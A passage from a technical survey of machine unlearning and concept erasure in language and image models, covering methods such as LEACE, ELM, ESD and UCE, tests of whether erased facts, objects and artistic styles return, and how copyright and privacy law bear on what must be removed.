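When a request covered half of what the model knew about a person, recall of the other half declined about as much as recall of facts about unrelated authors. The decline was general damage rather than forgetting that spread from the requested half. Adding to the request facts that the model had never learned hardly improved forgetting of the target facts, but it did much more damage outside the target.

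Kim and colleagues explain both results with an approximation. If *g*<sub>F</sub> is the gradient of the training loss on the forget set and *g*<sub>D</sub> is the gradient on some other data, one step of size η changes the loss on the other data by about

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta \, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

The inner product of the gradient on the facts to be removed and the gradient on the retained data is large when both point the same way across the model's weights. The two gradients overlapped little for facts the model had learned. They overlapped broadly for facts it had never learned, where there was nothing specific to undo.

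The lack of spread seems to conflict with the complete forgetting that Yamashita and colleagues achieved with 38 per cent coverage. But their descriptions mention many facts at once, and they kept training until the model had forgotten the remaining facts too, which also somewhat damaged its knowledge of other people.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues also have the model generate its own forget set. They prompt it five times for information about a person, and GPT-4o breaks the replies into subject-relation-object triplets. They then ask follow-up questions about each object, such as when a book the person wrote was published. They turn the results into questions and discard any that the model answers inconsistently.

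With gradient ascent on 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, the self-written forget set lowered the probability of the target answers from 0.99 to 0.37 and left the probability of retained answers at 0.62. The benchmark's own forget set lowered both further, to 0.30 and 0.33. The self-written set is still far from a perfect match, because 54 per cent of its facts were ones the researchers had never taught the model, compared with 91 per cent when a model was simply asked for questions and answers about the person.

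Both methods are limited to facts about named entities, and neither covers procedures.

### What a classifier can read

The second standard concerns internal representations, and researchers usually test it with a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, and its score is the sum of the results plus a constant. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, provides a way to make all such classifiers useless for detecting a chosen concept.

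Let *X* be the activation for a text, and let *Z* be 1 if the text is about koalas and 0 if it is not. LEACE edits the activations so that both groups have the same average:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 0] = \mu$$

This is equivalent to zero covariance between *X* and *Z*. To see why it defeats linear classifiers, take any weights *a* and constant *b*, and any loss ℓ that is convex in the score, as the usual training losses for linear classifiers are. For a convex loss, the average loss over many scores is at least the loss at the average score. Within each group the average score is *a*<sup>⊤</sup>μ + *b*, so

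$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^{\top}X + b,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_{z} \Pr(Z = z)\; \ell(a^{\top}\mu + b,\, z)$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every input the same score, *a*<sup>⊤</sup>μ + *b*. No linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant classifier.

The edit has an exact formula. With Σ for the covariance of the activations and Σ<sup>+1/2</sup> for the pseudo-inverse of its square root,

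$$r(X) = X - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (X - \mu)$$

Read from right to left, the formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, uses the projection *P* to pick out the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. This changes the activations less than any other edit of the same general form that equalises the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the formula removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

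Two groups can have the same average but very different distributions. Suppose that after the edit, every text about wombats has the value 1 in some direction, while three-quarters of texts about koalas have the value 0 and the rest have 4. Both groups average 1, so a linear classifier trained on this direction would learn nothing. But a rule that picks out every value other than 1 would find all the koala texts. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so it could use such a rule.

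Even for linear classifiers, equal averages limit the average loss but not every measure of performance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out. In the same example, a randomly chosen wombat text has a higher value than a randomly chosen koala text 75 per cent of the time, so the raw value still helps to rank them. The research group EleutherAI warns that a variant of LEACE that uses each example's true label can even increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. Other methods aim to make the representation statistically independent of the concept, which would defeat every classifier.

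### Weights tied to a concept

Activations depend on the input, so a tester might prefer to examine the weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues looked for "concept vectors", groups of weights tied to one concept. They used vocabulary projection, which treats a weight vector as a final activation and calculates which tokens it would make more probable. If the top tokens were "koala", "eucalyptus" and "marsupial", the vector would be a candidate concept vector for koalas.

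The ConceptVectors benchmark contains hundreds of vectors from two open language models, each associated with a concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial prompts. This result is stronger evidence that the vectors store the knowledge than a resemblance between a vector and a list of words would be. It does not show that each concept is stored in only one place, and a test of known vectors would miss any other places.

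*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier could detect from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning, even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed material. A model that can no longer state anything about a subject can therefore still differ measurably from one that never learned it.

### Imitating a novice

Most unlearning methods specify what a model should stop doing but not what it should do instead. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, provide a target for a whole subject. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares the model's predictions after two introductions, one presenting the text as an expert's and the other as a novice's. For the next token *x<sub>t</sub>*, the target is

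$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t) \left( \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})} \right)^{\eta}$$

where every probability comes from the original model and also depends on the text so far. The number η sets the strength. The early version of RMU used a similar contrast to find a direction in the activations, whereas ELM applies it to the output probabilities.

A simplified example with invented numbers and η = 1 shows the effect:

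| Next word | Original | Novice | Expert | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Vague term | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

ELM adds small sets of weights to the early layers and trains them so that the model matches this target on text about the subject and the original model on other text. For smaller models, it adds a third loss that keeps the writing fluent.

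The main tests concerned dangerous subjects. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on four-option biology questions fell from 71.3 to 32.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 63.7 to 61.6 per cent. RMU was less effective, reducing biology accuracy only to 46.2 per cent, and it lowered accuracy on the broad test further, to 56.5 per cent. On Zephyr-7B the two methods performed about equally on both tests.

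Gandikota and colleagues also report that ELM's text was more fluent than that of other methods, but their figures support this only for Zephyr. They measured fluency by how predictable the text was to a second model, where lower scores mean more fluent text. ELM scored 10.9 on Zephyr, compared with 24.8 for RMU, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct it scored 7.4 and RMU scored 3.0.

ELM's results also depend on the forget set. In a later Harry Potter experiment by Zhu and colleagues, ELM removed much more knowledge when the forget set contained textbook chapters than when it contained excerpts from the novels. Having a clear target for each token therefore does not ensure that the examples cover the subject.

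### Erasing an object from an image generator

ELM grew out of earlier work on image generators, where the third standard is the natural one. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps 50 steps. At each step it uses the text prompt to help predict the noise in the current image.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method, trains an image model to steer away from an unwanted concept. To erase koalas, for example, ESD has the original model make two predictions at a given step, one with the prompt "koala" and one with no prompt. The difference between them shows which way the prompt pushes the picture. ESD trains the model to match the no-prompt prediction shifted in the opposite direction, so that the prompt "koala" leads it away from koalas.

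Other methods change the weights in one calculation, without training. In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the developer pairs the target with an anchor, such as "animal" for "koala". Let *W* be a matrix that passes the prompt's meaning to the image layers. The columns of *C*<sub>1</sub> represent the targets, those of *C*<sub>\*</sub> their anchors and those of *C*<sub>0</sub> the concepts to keep. UCE finds the change Δ that minimises

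$$\lVert (W + \Delta) C_1 - W C_* \rVert^2 + \lVert (W + \Delta) C_0 - W C_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term makes "koala" act like "animal", and the second keeps other words working as before. The terms conflict when the model represents one of those other words much like "koala", because one matrix has to map two nearly identical inputs to different outputs.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same objective but allows only a rotation of the matrix. In a small experiment with "cat", halving all the weights in the matrix had little effect on the pictures, while slightly rotating the whole layer changed what they showed. Rotating each neuron separately spoiled the picture quality. Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude that the directions of the neurons carry the concept. A version of their method can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

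### Objects that come back

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways erasure might work. The prompt may no longer lead the model to the concept, or the model may have become unlikely to produce the concept however the picture begins. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly to remove objects, and used classifiers to check whether the concept still appeared.

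The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the removed concept still appeared, for six of the methods. In the second column of results, the researchers searched for an artificial "word" that would bring the concept back. In the third, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the treated model finished the picture. The last column shows how often the model correctly produced unrelated concepts. ESD-x changes only the layers that take in the prompt, whereas ESD-u changes the weights of the image network more generally.

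| Method | Ordinary prompt | Artificial word | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All six methods appeared to work on ordinary prompts, but UCE and ESD-x had mostly cut the link between the word and the object. The methods that resisted the other tests did more damage to unrelated concepts. A method that resisted one test did not always resist another. STEREO withstood the artificial words fairly well, but when the original model started the pictures, the concept returned in a fifth of them. Adding random noise during generation also recovered some concepts that the optimised inputs had not.

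These tests may overstate what remained in the weights. Searching for an artificial word can supply information about the object's appearance, and a picture that is one-fifth finished may already contain the object's outline. Lu and colleagues had no model trained without the objects for comparison, and such a model might also have produced some of them with the same help. But this help cannot explain the large differences between methods, because all the methods were tested in the same way.

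### Neighbours that suffer

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark that measures how erasing one concept damages related ones. For example, after erasing "cat", they asked for the same thing under other names, such as "kitten", and for similar animals, such as tigers. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier matched to the requested concept, averaged over 10 erased objects.

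| Method | Erased object | Other names for it | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE left similar objects almost unharmed but often failed to remove the target. The other four methods each lowered accuracy on similar objects by about 20 percentage points, although they differed a good deal in how thoroughly they removed the target and its other names. Stronger removal therefore did not always do more damage to similar objects, but it did when they belonged to the same narrow category as the target. After Receler erased concepts such as "goldfish", accuracy on relatives such as guppies and koi fell from 92.1 to 36.7 per cent, while with MACE it fell to 66.9. In another example, models that had lost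 "koala" could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly.

Erasing a concept can also leave some versions of it intact or affect other concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" did not erase "red car", while erasing "red car" affected "red bus". Erasing the narrower concepts one after another removed the broad one more effectively than erasing them all at once. Related words can also bring a concept back. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that requesting "a painting of starry night" restored an artist's erased style.

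After a concept is removed, some substitution of similar concepts is correct. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. A classifier retrained without one class tends to assign pictures of that class to the most similar remaining classes, so it might label cats as dogs. Existing methods lowered the probability of the removed class without reproducing this pattern, and a test based on the nearest class could detect their use. By the same reasoning, an image generator that draws a wombat when asked for a koala may be closer to one that never learned about koalas than a generator that draws a random landscape. Removing koalas should still not make its drawings of wombats worse.

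Newer methods try to change only the target concept. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates which directions in the activations respond to the concept, penalises changes outside them and intervenes only when the response is strong. The paper reports better results than the average of five earlier methods, but still describes erasing a concept without disturbing others as a central challenge.

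### Losing "wizard" and keeping "magic"

A theorem by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, relates this difficulty to overlap. They work with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, and describe each picture as a weighted sum of concepts plus a small remainder. Erasing a concept means deleting its part of the sum. Let *w* be the total weight of the target concepts in a picture, *v* the total weight of everything else and ε the size of the remainder. Then:

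- The picture's score for the target falls by at least *αw*, where α is the lowest similarity between the target query and the deleted concepts.
- Its score for a concept that should stay changes by at most *ηw*, where η is the highest similarity between that concept's query and the deleted ones.
- Its remaining score for the target is at most *βv* + ε, where β is the highest similarity between the target query and the concepts that stay.

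In an invented example, a picture of a wizard conjuring fire has values of 0.6 for *w*, 0.8 for *v* and 0.9 for α. Deleting "wizard" lowers the wizard score by at least 0.54. If "bicycle" has a similarity of 0.05 to "wizard", its score can change by at most 0.03. If "magic" has a similarity of 0.5, its score can change by up to 0.30, and the remaining magic can leave a wizard score of up to 0.40. Because the two concepts overlap, deleting "wizard" can both damage "magic" and leave some of "wizard" behind. These figures are limits rather than predictions, and they depend on the list of concepts describing the picture well.

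Whether a model could lose "wizard" and keep "magic" also depends on the standard. The triplet definition requires removing "wizards practise magic" but allows the model to keep "magic is common in fairy tales". The model could lose the word "wizard", its link to Merlin and the tendency to add a pointed hat. But if it keeps "old man", "robe" and "casting a spell", a user can still get a wizard by combining them in a request. To prevent that, the developer would have to damage concepts that should stay or block the combination with a filter.

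Removing "magic" while keeping "wizard" would be harder still. The model could still draw an old man in unusual clothes, but most of its other output about wizards would no longer make sense without magic.

### When a concept has clear edges

A concept is easiest to remove when people agree on what belongs to it, the model represents it differently from what should stay, and nobody can reconstruct it from what remains. An invented author in TOFU nearly meets these conditions. The name identifies the relevant facts, no other knowledge depends on them, and nobody could infer the author's birthplace from general knowledge. Even so, the experiments on removing knowledge about people show that a forget set must cover most of what the model knows about the person, and that removal may damage the model's knowledge of similar people.

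Zoologists agree on which animals are koalas, but an image model draws koalas using features they share with other animals. A developer can measure that overlap before removing koalas from the model, and can test tree kangaroos and wombats as well as koalas. Removing "wizard" fails because its parts are useful elsewhere, and removing "magic" fails because other concepts depend on it. A scientific field has both problems, since it shares methods and vocabulary with neighbouring fields and they rely on its results. A developer removing a field therefore has to choose which neighbouring knowledge to give up.

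## Style

A style is harder to specify for removal than a scientific field, because it contains no statements that a developer could list or deny. It also isn't confined to one passage or picture that could be deleted, since a model can use Van Gogh's brushwork in a new picture of a petrol station. To find out whether a model still has a style, a tester has to ask for new content and judge how the model renders it.

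### Name, link and ability

A request to remove an artist's style can concern three things:

- The name "Van Gogh", along with whatever the model can state about the man.
- The link that makes the name call up the style.
- The ability to produce the style, however someone asks for it.

A model can lose the ability to produce a style, the link between that style and its creator's name, or knowledge of facts about them, without losing the others. A filter that rejects prompts containing the name leaves the link and the ability in the weights. An edit that makes a model treat "Van Gogh" as "painter" cuts the link, but Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that a user may still get the style by describing brushstrokes and textures. Conversely, a language model that could no longer write like Dickens might still give his date of birth and explain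 that he wrote long sentences.

### Eleven Dutch authors

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tried to measure style in text separately from copying. They chose about three works by each of 11 Dutch authors from before 1900 and used language models to translate passages into English and modern Dutch. From these they made about 500 pairs of a request and an excerpt. Each request was for a scene in the style of the author or work and mentioned characters, settings or events from the excerpt.

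For each language, researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion weights, on all the pairs. They then applied NPO with a KL retain loss to remove about 130 pairs and keep about 350. The forget set covered every book by some authors and only certain books by others.

A second model, GPT-5-nano, compared each output with the original excerpt. It scored writing style on vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, organisation and tone, with the most weight on the first two. A separate score for narrative voice covered features such as point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. Four more scores covered content: characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building. Each score had five possible values, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical), with 0.3 meaning "somewhat different".

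The table gives average scores on the forget set. "Shared wording" combines exact matches with two measures of overlap. The published averages after NPO are ranges that cover both languages, with a single range for style and content.

| Language and measure | Untouched model | Fine-tuned | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, shared wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| English, style | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
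| English, content | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dutch, shared wording | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Dutch, style | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dutch, content | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

Exact matches fell to zero. Writing style and narrative voice, scored separately, fell from near 1.0 to roughly 0.25–0.35. Some outputs were still rated very similar or nearly identical to the excerpt on at least one measure, most often world-building and character.

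### Residue or ordinary resemblance

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that NPO leaves detectable traces of style. Some of the remaining style score is ordinary resemblance, though, because the untouched model did not score zero either. The treated model scored only 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the untouched model in English, and 0.15 to 0.23 higher in Dutch. On the passages meant to stay, the untouched English model scored 0.30 for style before it had trained on any of them, about the same as the treated models scored on the forget set.

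The paper supports its conclusion with equivalence tests, which check whether two averages can be shown to lie within 0.1 of each other. The published tests cover only the retained passages, and the averages the paper labels as the baseline are those of the fine-tuned model. For English plot similarity, the "baseline" is 0.98, although the untouched model averaged 0.27 for content on those passages. The tests therefore compare the fine-tuned model before and after NPO on text it was meant to retain, and don't show whether scores on the forget set returned to the untouched model's level.

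The paper also argues that style is a separate kind of memorisation, because NPO reduced shared wording by more than the other scores. But fine-tuning had also raised shared wording by more. In English, NPO reversed 92 to 94 per cent of the rise in shared wording and 84 to 94 per cent of the rise in style. In Dutch, it reversed 90 to 92 per cent of the rise in shared wording and 74 to 83 per cent of the rise in style, so the Dutch results are the better evidence that NPO removes style less completely than wording.

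Even the Dutch gap has several possible explanations besides residue:

- The paper describes the prompts in two ways, once as more abstract for the untouched model and once as the same for all models. Vaguer prompts would have lowered the untouched model's scores.
- Where only some of an author's books were in the forget set, the retained books still taught that author's style. A correctly untrained model should keep it.
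- The vocabulary and sentence rhythm partly belong to the models that translated the passages, and the retained passages carry the same habits.

Scharrenberg and Sun could have dealt with all three by comparing the treated models with copies fine-tuned on the retained pairs alone. They did not train such copies, although they estimate that the whole project took only about 30 hours of GPU time.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether style carries over to new content. The fine-tuned and treated models received the training requests as prompts, and the fine-tuned models mostly answered by reciting the excerpt, which naturally matches its source in style. The models were never asked for a scene the author had not written, so we don't know whether they ever learned to write new material in the author's style.

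The judge is another weak point. It came within 0.2 of the intended score in 237 of 250 trial runs, but the researchers wrote those test pairs themselves, and no literary scholar or lawyer checked its scores. Scharrenberg and Sun also caution that a larger model might memorise more and respond differently to NPO.

### Measuring a painter's style

It is easier to ask for new content with pictures, but the usual tests still depend on the artist's name. In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to erase the styles of 100 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping those of 100 others. Every prompt was "Image in the style of" followed by an artist's name. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt, so a lower score for the erased artists counts as better erasure. The last column gives CLIP scores for ordinary captions.

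| Method | Erased artists | Artists to keep | Ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 29.6 | 28.9 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 21.4 | 26.3 | 19.2 |
| ESD-u | 19.7 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.8 | 28.8 | 31.3 |

ESD-u had the lowest score for the artists whose styles were meant to be erased, but its score for the artists whose styles were meant to be kept was just as low. UCE did badly on ordinary captions, so part of its apparent success may be because the model no longer follows prompts well. Prompts that name an artist but no subject can't be used to distinguish a picture without the artist's style from a picture of nothing in particular.

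Semantic Surgery has the best balance in the table, and it does not change the image model's weights. It compares the prompt's internal representation with that of each listed artist and, if one is similar enough, subtracts that artist's contribution before the model starts to generate the image. The model can therefore still paint in all 100 styles when someone runs it without this step. A method can score well on a test based on names by breaking the link between an artist's name and style, and the test cannot detect whether the model can still produce that style.

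Judging the pictures themselves gives a less favourable result. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the style of Van Gogh or the contemporary illustrator Kelly McKernan with ten methods, then asked GPT-5 to identify the style of the resulting pictures. The table shows six of the methods, including the paper's own, NLCE. GLoCE is an earlier method that tries to change only the part of the picture where the concept appears.

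| Method | Van Gogh still recognised | Other artists recognised | McKernan still recognised | Other artists recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 95% | 95% | 80% | 83% |
| UCE | 95% | 98% | 80% | 81% |
| ESD-u | 100% | 98% | 100% | 72% |
| MACE | 80% | 97% | 74% | 75% |
| GLoCE | 96% | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| RECE | 80% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| NLCE | 55% | 97% | 55% | 90% |

The best result for Van Gogh still left his style recognisable in more than half of the pictures. ESD-u, which looked the most thorough by CLIP score, left both styles recognisable every time. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since one erased 100 artists and the other erased one at a time. GPT-5 may also have recognised a painter partly by a typical subject. However, the gap is large enough to make a low CLIP score poor evidence that a style has gone.

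Shi and colleagues also measured how different the treated model's pictures looked from the erased artist's work, with a higher number meaning a greater difference. A picture can change a great deal and still be recognisable as the artist's style. GLoCE and NLCE had similar scores for Van Gogh (0.43 and 0.45), but GPT-5 recognised his style in 96 per cent of one method's pictures and 55 per cent of the other's.

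### A more dispersed target

One possible reason for these weak results is that a style depends on more of the model than an object does. Zhang and colleagues tested this on more than 70 erased concepts of each of three kinds: artists' styles, objects and celebrities. They started from the original image model and replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from a model that had undergone erasure. The components were 16 of the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. If *p<sub>u</sub>* is the share of the total erasure effect that component *u* produced alone, the dispersion score for a concept *c* is

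$$N(c) = \frac{1}{16 \sum_{u=1}^{16} p_u^2}$$

The score is 1 if all 16 components contribute equally and 1/16 if one does everything.

| | Artists' styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion score | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Share from the strongest component | 21% | 26% | 72% |
| Share from the strongest five | 66% | 70% | 89% |

Multiplying the dispersion score by 16 gives a rough count of how many components matter: about 11 for styles, 10 for objects and 4 for celebrities. Styles are the most dispersed, but only slightly more than objects. Some of the larger gap between objects and celebrities may come from the measure, because the celebrity figures use a face-recognition score and the other two use CLIP.

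The finding concerns where erasure takes effect, which is not necessarily where the model stores the style. The researchers swapped only layers that take in the prompt, so the finding may better describe how the model links a name to a style than how it paints in that style.

They also measured the damage each erasure did to other concepts. For every target they chose 24 of these, eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant. After style erasure, the closely related concepts accounted for 34.5 per cent of the damage and the distant ones for 32.5 per cent, a nearly even spread. After object erasure, the figures were 39.4 and 29.4 per cent. A second measure of visual change gave a similar pattern. A developer who protects only similar painters would therefore miss much of the damage, although these shares do not show how large the damage was.

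### Damage to other painters

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports the size of the damage for particular painters using FID, a score that is lower when two sets of pictures are statistically more alike. The table shows the results of erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. All the rows except the one for CARE, the paper's own method, come from an earlier paper.

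| Method | CLIP score for Van Gogh | Change to Picasso | Change to Monet | Change to Warhol | Change to Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 29.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 28.8 | 71.7 | 138.7 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| MACE | 27.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 83.4 | 75.4 |
| SPM | 24.8 | 62.3 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| AdaVD | 24.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 23.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

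Concept Ablation hardly lowered the score for Van Gogh but greatly changed the other painters' styles. When the target was Monet, it changed Warhol's style by 208.4, compared with 7.2 for CARE. The damage did not consistently depend on how similar a style was to Van Gogh's. Monet's style, probably the closest of the four to Van Gogh's, changed most under Concept Ablation and least under SPM, AdaVD and CARE.

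AdaVD and CARE do so little damage largely because they act only while the model is drawing, and only when the prompt resembles the target. AdaVD subtracts the part of the prompt's representation that points in Van Gogh's direction, *t*. CARE first adjusts that direction to spare what other concepts share with it:

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^{\top} B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of *B* represent *M* concepts to keep, *I* is the identity matrix and γ sets how much protection the kept concepts get, with smaller values giving more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *t* has one part shared with the kept concepts and one part unique to Van Gogh, both of size 1. If the kept concepts have an average squared size of 1 along the shared part and 0 along the unique part, a γ of 0.2 divides the shared part by 1.2 and the unique part by 0.2, so the unique part counts six times as much. Too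 much protection can keep the target concept from being removed. In a test on the actor Bruce Lee, lowering γ from 0.2 to 0.1 left him almost as recognisable to CLIP as in the untreated model.

Like Semantic Surgery, these two methods leave the weights alone, so the least damaging methods in both comparisons are forms of suppression.

### Requests that leave out the name

All of these scores come from prompts that name the artist. Prompts that describe the style or give an example of it would better test whether the model can still produce it, but few such results have been published. In one, the prompt "a painting of starry night" brought back an erased style. Optimised artificial words restored erased objects in most pictures after UCE and ESD-x, and the same may well be true of styles.

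Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, explain why a concept's name is a poor target for erasure. A model learns a concept from many different captions, so a whole region of prompt representations can produce it, but keyword erasure trains on only one point in that region. When they added moderate random noise to the representation of "a photo of church", a classifier still listed a church among its top five guesses for 91 per cent of the pictures.

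Their remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that share a context. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, for example, the model is trained to respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as it would to a neutral substitute followed by "waving". Both prompts include the waving, so only the person has to change. When they added this to ESD and erased five objects, the success rate for erasure rose from 89 to 95 per cent, and the rate for keeping other objects rose from 47 to 73 per cent. Adding more varied prompts without pairing them had raised erasure to 99 per cent but lowered the rate for keeping other objects to 35 per cent.

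The same idea fits style well. The prompts "A harbour in the style of Van Gogh" and "a painting of a harbour" differ only in style, and adding descriptions of his brushwork to the first would extend the removal beyond his name. A full test would include requests for the style by name, by description and by example picture, with subjects he painted and others he did not.

### Style without content, and content without style

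Developers of image models can already weaken a style while keeping much of the requested content, at least when the user names the artist. Zhang and colleagues designed CAPE for this purpose. It varies the content around a request to find what stays constant with the style, then suppresses that while the model generates the image. They report that CAPE weakened brushstrokes, textures and local colour while changing the main objects and composition less than earlier methods did. No experiment here establishes that a model has lost the ability to produce a style but can still produce everything else. The dispersed damage suggests that this would be difficult, since painters' styles share textures, colours and outlines with one another and with ordinary pictures.

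Removing content while keeping the style should be easier, because the model can usually still learn the style from other works. For example, a model that can no longer draw cats could still paint a dog in Van Gogh's style.

There is not yet good evidence that unlearning can remove style from a text model without also removing content, or the reverse. In the Dutch experiment, NPO lowered the style and content scores by statistically indistinguishable amounts in both languages. This is unsurprising, because every passage in the forget set contained both, and nothing in the training indicated which to keep. Separating them would require paired examples, such as the same scene written in the author's voice and in plain prose.

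Some styles may not be separable from their content. Shi and colleagues used a test set of ten "artists", one of which is *Ajin: Demi-Human*, a manga series. A picture with the series' line work but none of its characters might not count as being in its style, while the characters might still be recognisable as *Ajin* if they were painted in watercolour.

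## What copyright and privacy law ask to be removed

The law behind a request partly determines whether a developer has to remove a style. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, but not the ideas themselves. Privacy law gives people rights over information about themselves, however it is worded. Removing a text's expression from a model can therefore satisfy copyright law but leave personal information that privacy law covers.

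### Ideas and expression

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, extends copyright to expressions but not to ideas, procedures or mathematical concepts as such. A model that recites a page of a recent novel clearly reproduces its author's expression. Copyright usually does not cover facts. The first journalist to report that Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds could object to someone copying the article, but not to someone stating the figure. An article in Lawfare describes a similar theory about training under US law, which holds that extracting facts and statistics from a text does not use its expression unless the model later reproduces the text in its output.

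It is harder to tell whether copyright covers plots, characters and close paraphrases. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 US case, the owner of a play about a marriage that joins a Jewish and an Irish family sued over a film with the same theme. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a play can be described in more and more general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, and that at some point the description becomes an idea that anyone may use. He doubted that anyone could say where that point is. The owner lost because the film had taken only a theme and some stock characters.

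Any author may write about a boy who discovers he is a wizard and goes away to a school of magic, but a retelling that follows one novel scene by scene, with the same characters, could infringe even if none of its sentences match the novel's.

Copyright therefore fits neither untraining nor knowledge-level unlearning, the two classes researchers have put it in. After untraining, a model may still recite wording it learned from quotations and near-copies elsewhere, while knowledge-level unlearning would also remove facts that copyright does not protect. Some results that look like failed unlearning may be close to what a publisher can demand. For example, one version of SimNPO stopped most recitation of the Harry Potter novels but hardly changed the model's answers to questions about them. If those answers are short statements about the story, they are much less likely to infringe than the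 recited pages.

### How far the law reaches into style

Copyright usually doesn't protect a general style of writing or painting either, but Scharrenberg and Sun read EU law more broadly. They include stylistic choices, narrative structure and character development among the features that can make two works substantially similar. Under their reading, a developer could stop a model from reciting any of its training data and still face a copyright claim.

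The EU's test of originality gives them some support. Under it, copyright protects the author's own intellectual creation, however short. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright could cover an 11-word extract if it expressed such a creation. Choices of rhythm, viewpoint and order can be creative in this sense, so copying many of them from one book might infringe.

But those are choices made in a particular work, and a new story in an author's general manner can be written without copying any of them. In *Mio and konektra* (2025), two disputes about furniture, the same court asked whether creative elements of the protected work were recognisable in the other object, rather than whether the two objects gave the same overall impression. Scharrenberg and Sun accept that copyright does not protect ideas, allow for exceptions such as parody and pastiche, and want legal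 experts to validate their scores.

The experiment also compared each output with one specific excerpt. A high style score could help show that a model copied from that excerpt, which would matter on either reading, but it would not make a new scene in the same voice unlawful. The narrower reading, in which style is part of the evidence of copying but is not itself protected, seems more likely to hold.

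### Whether the weights are a copy

Copyright restricts making copies as well as showing them to people. If a model's weights are a copy of a novel, the developer could be liable even if the model never outputs the novel's text.

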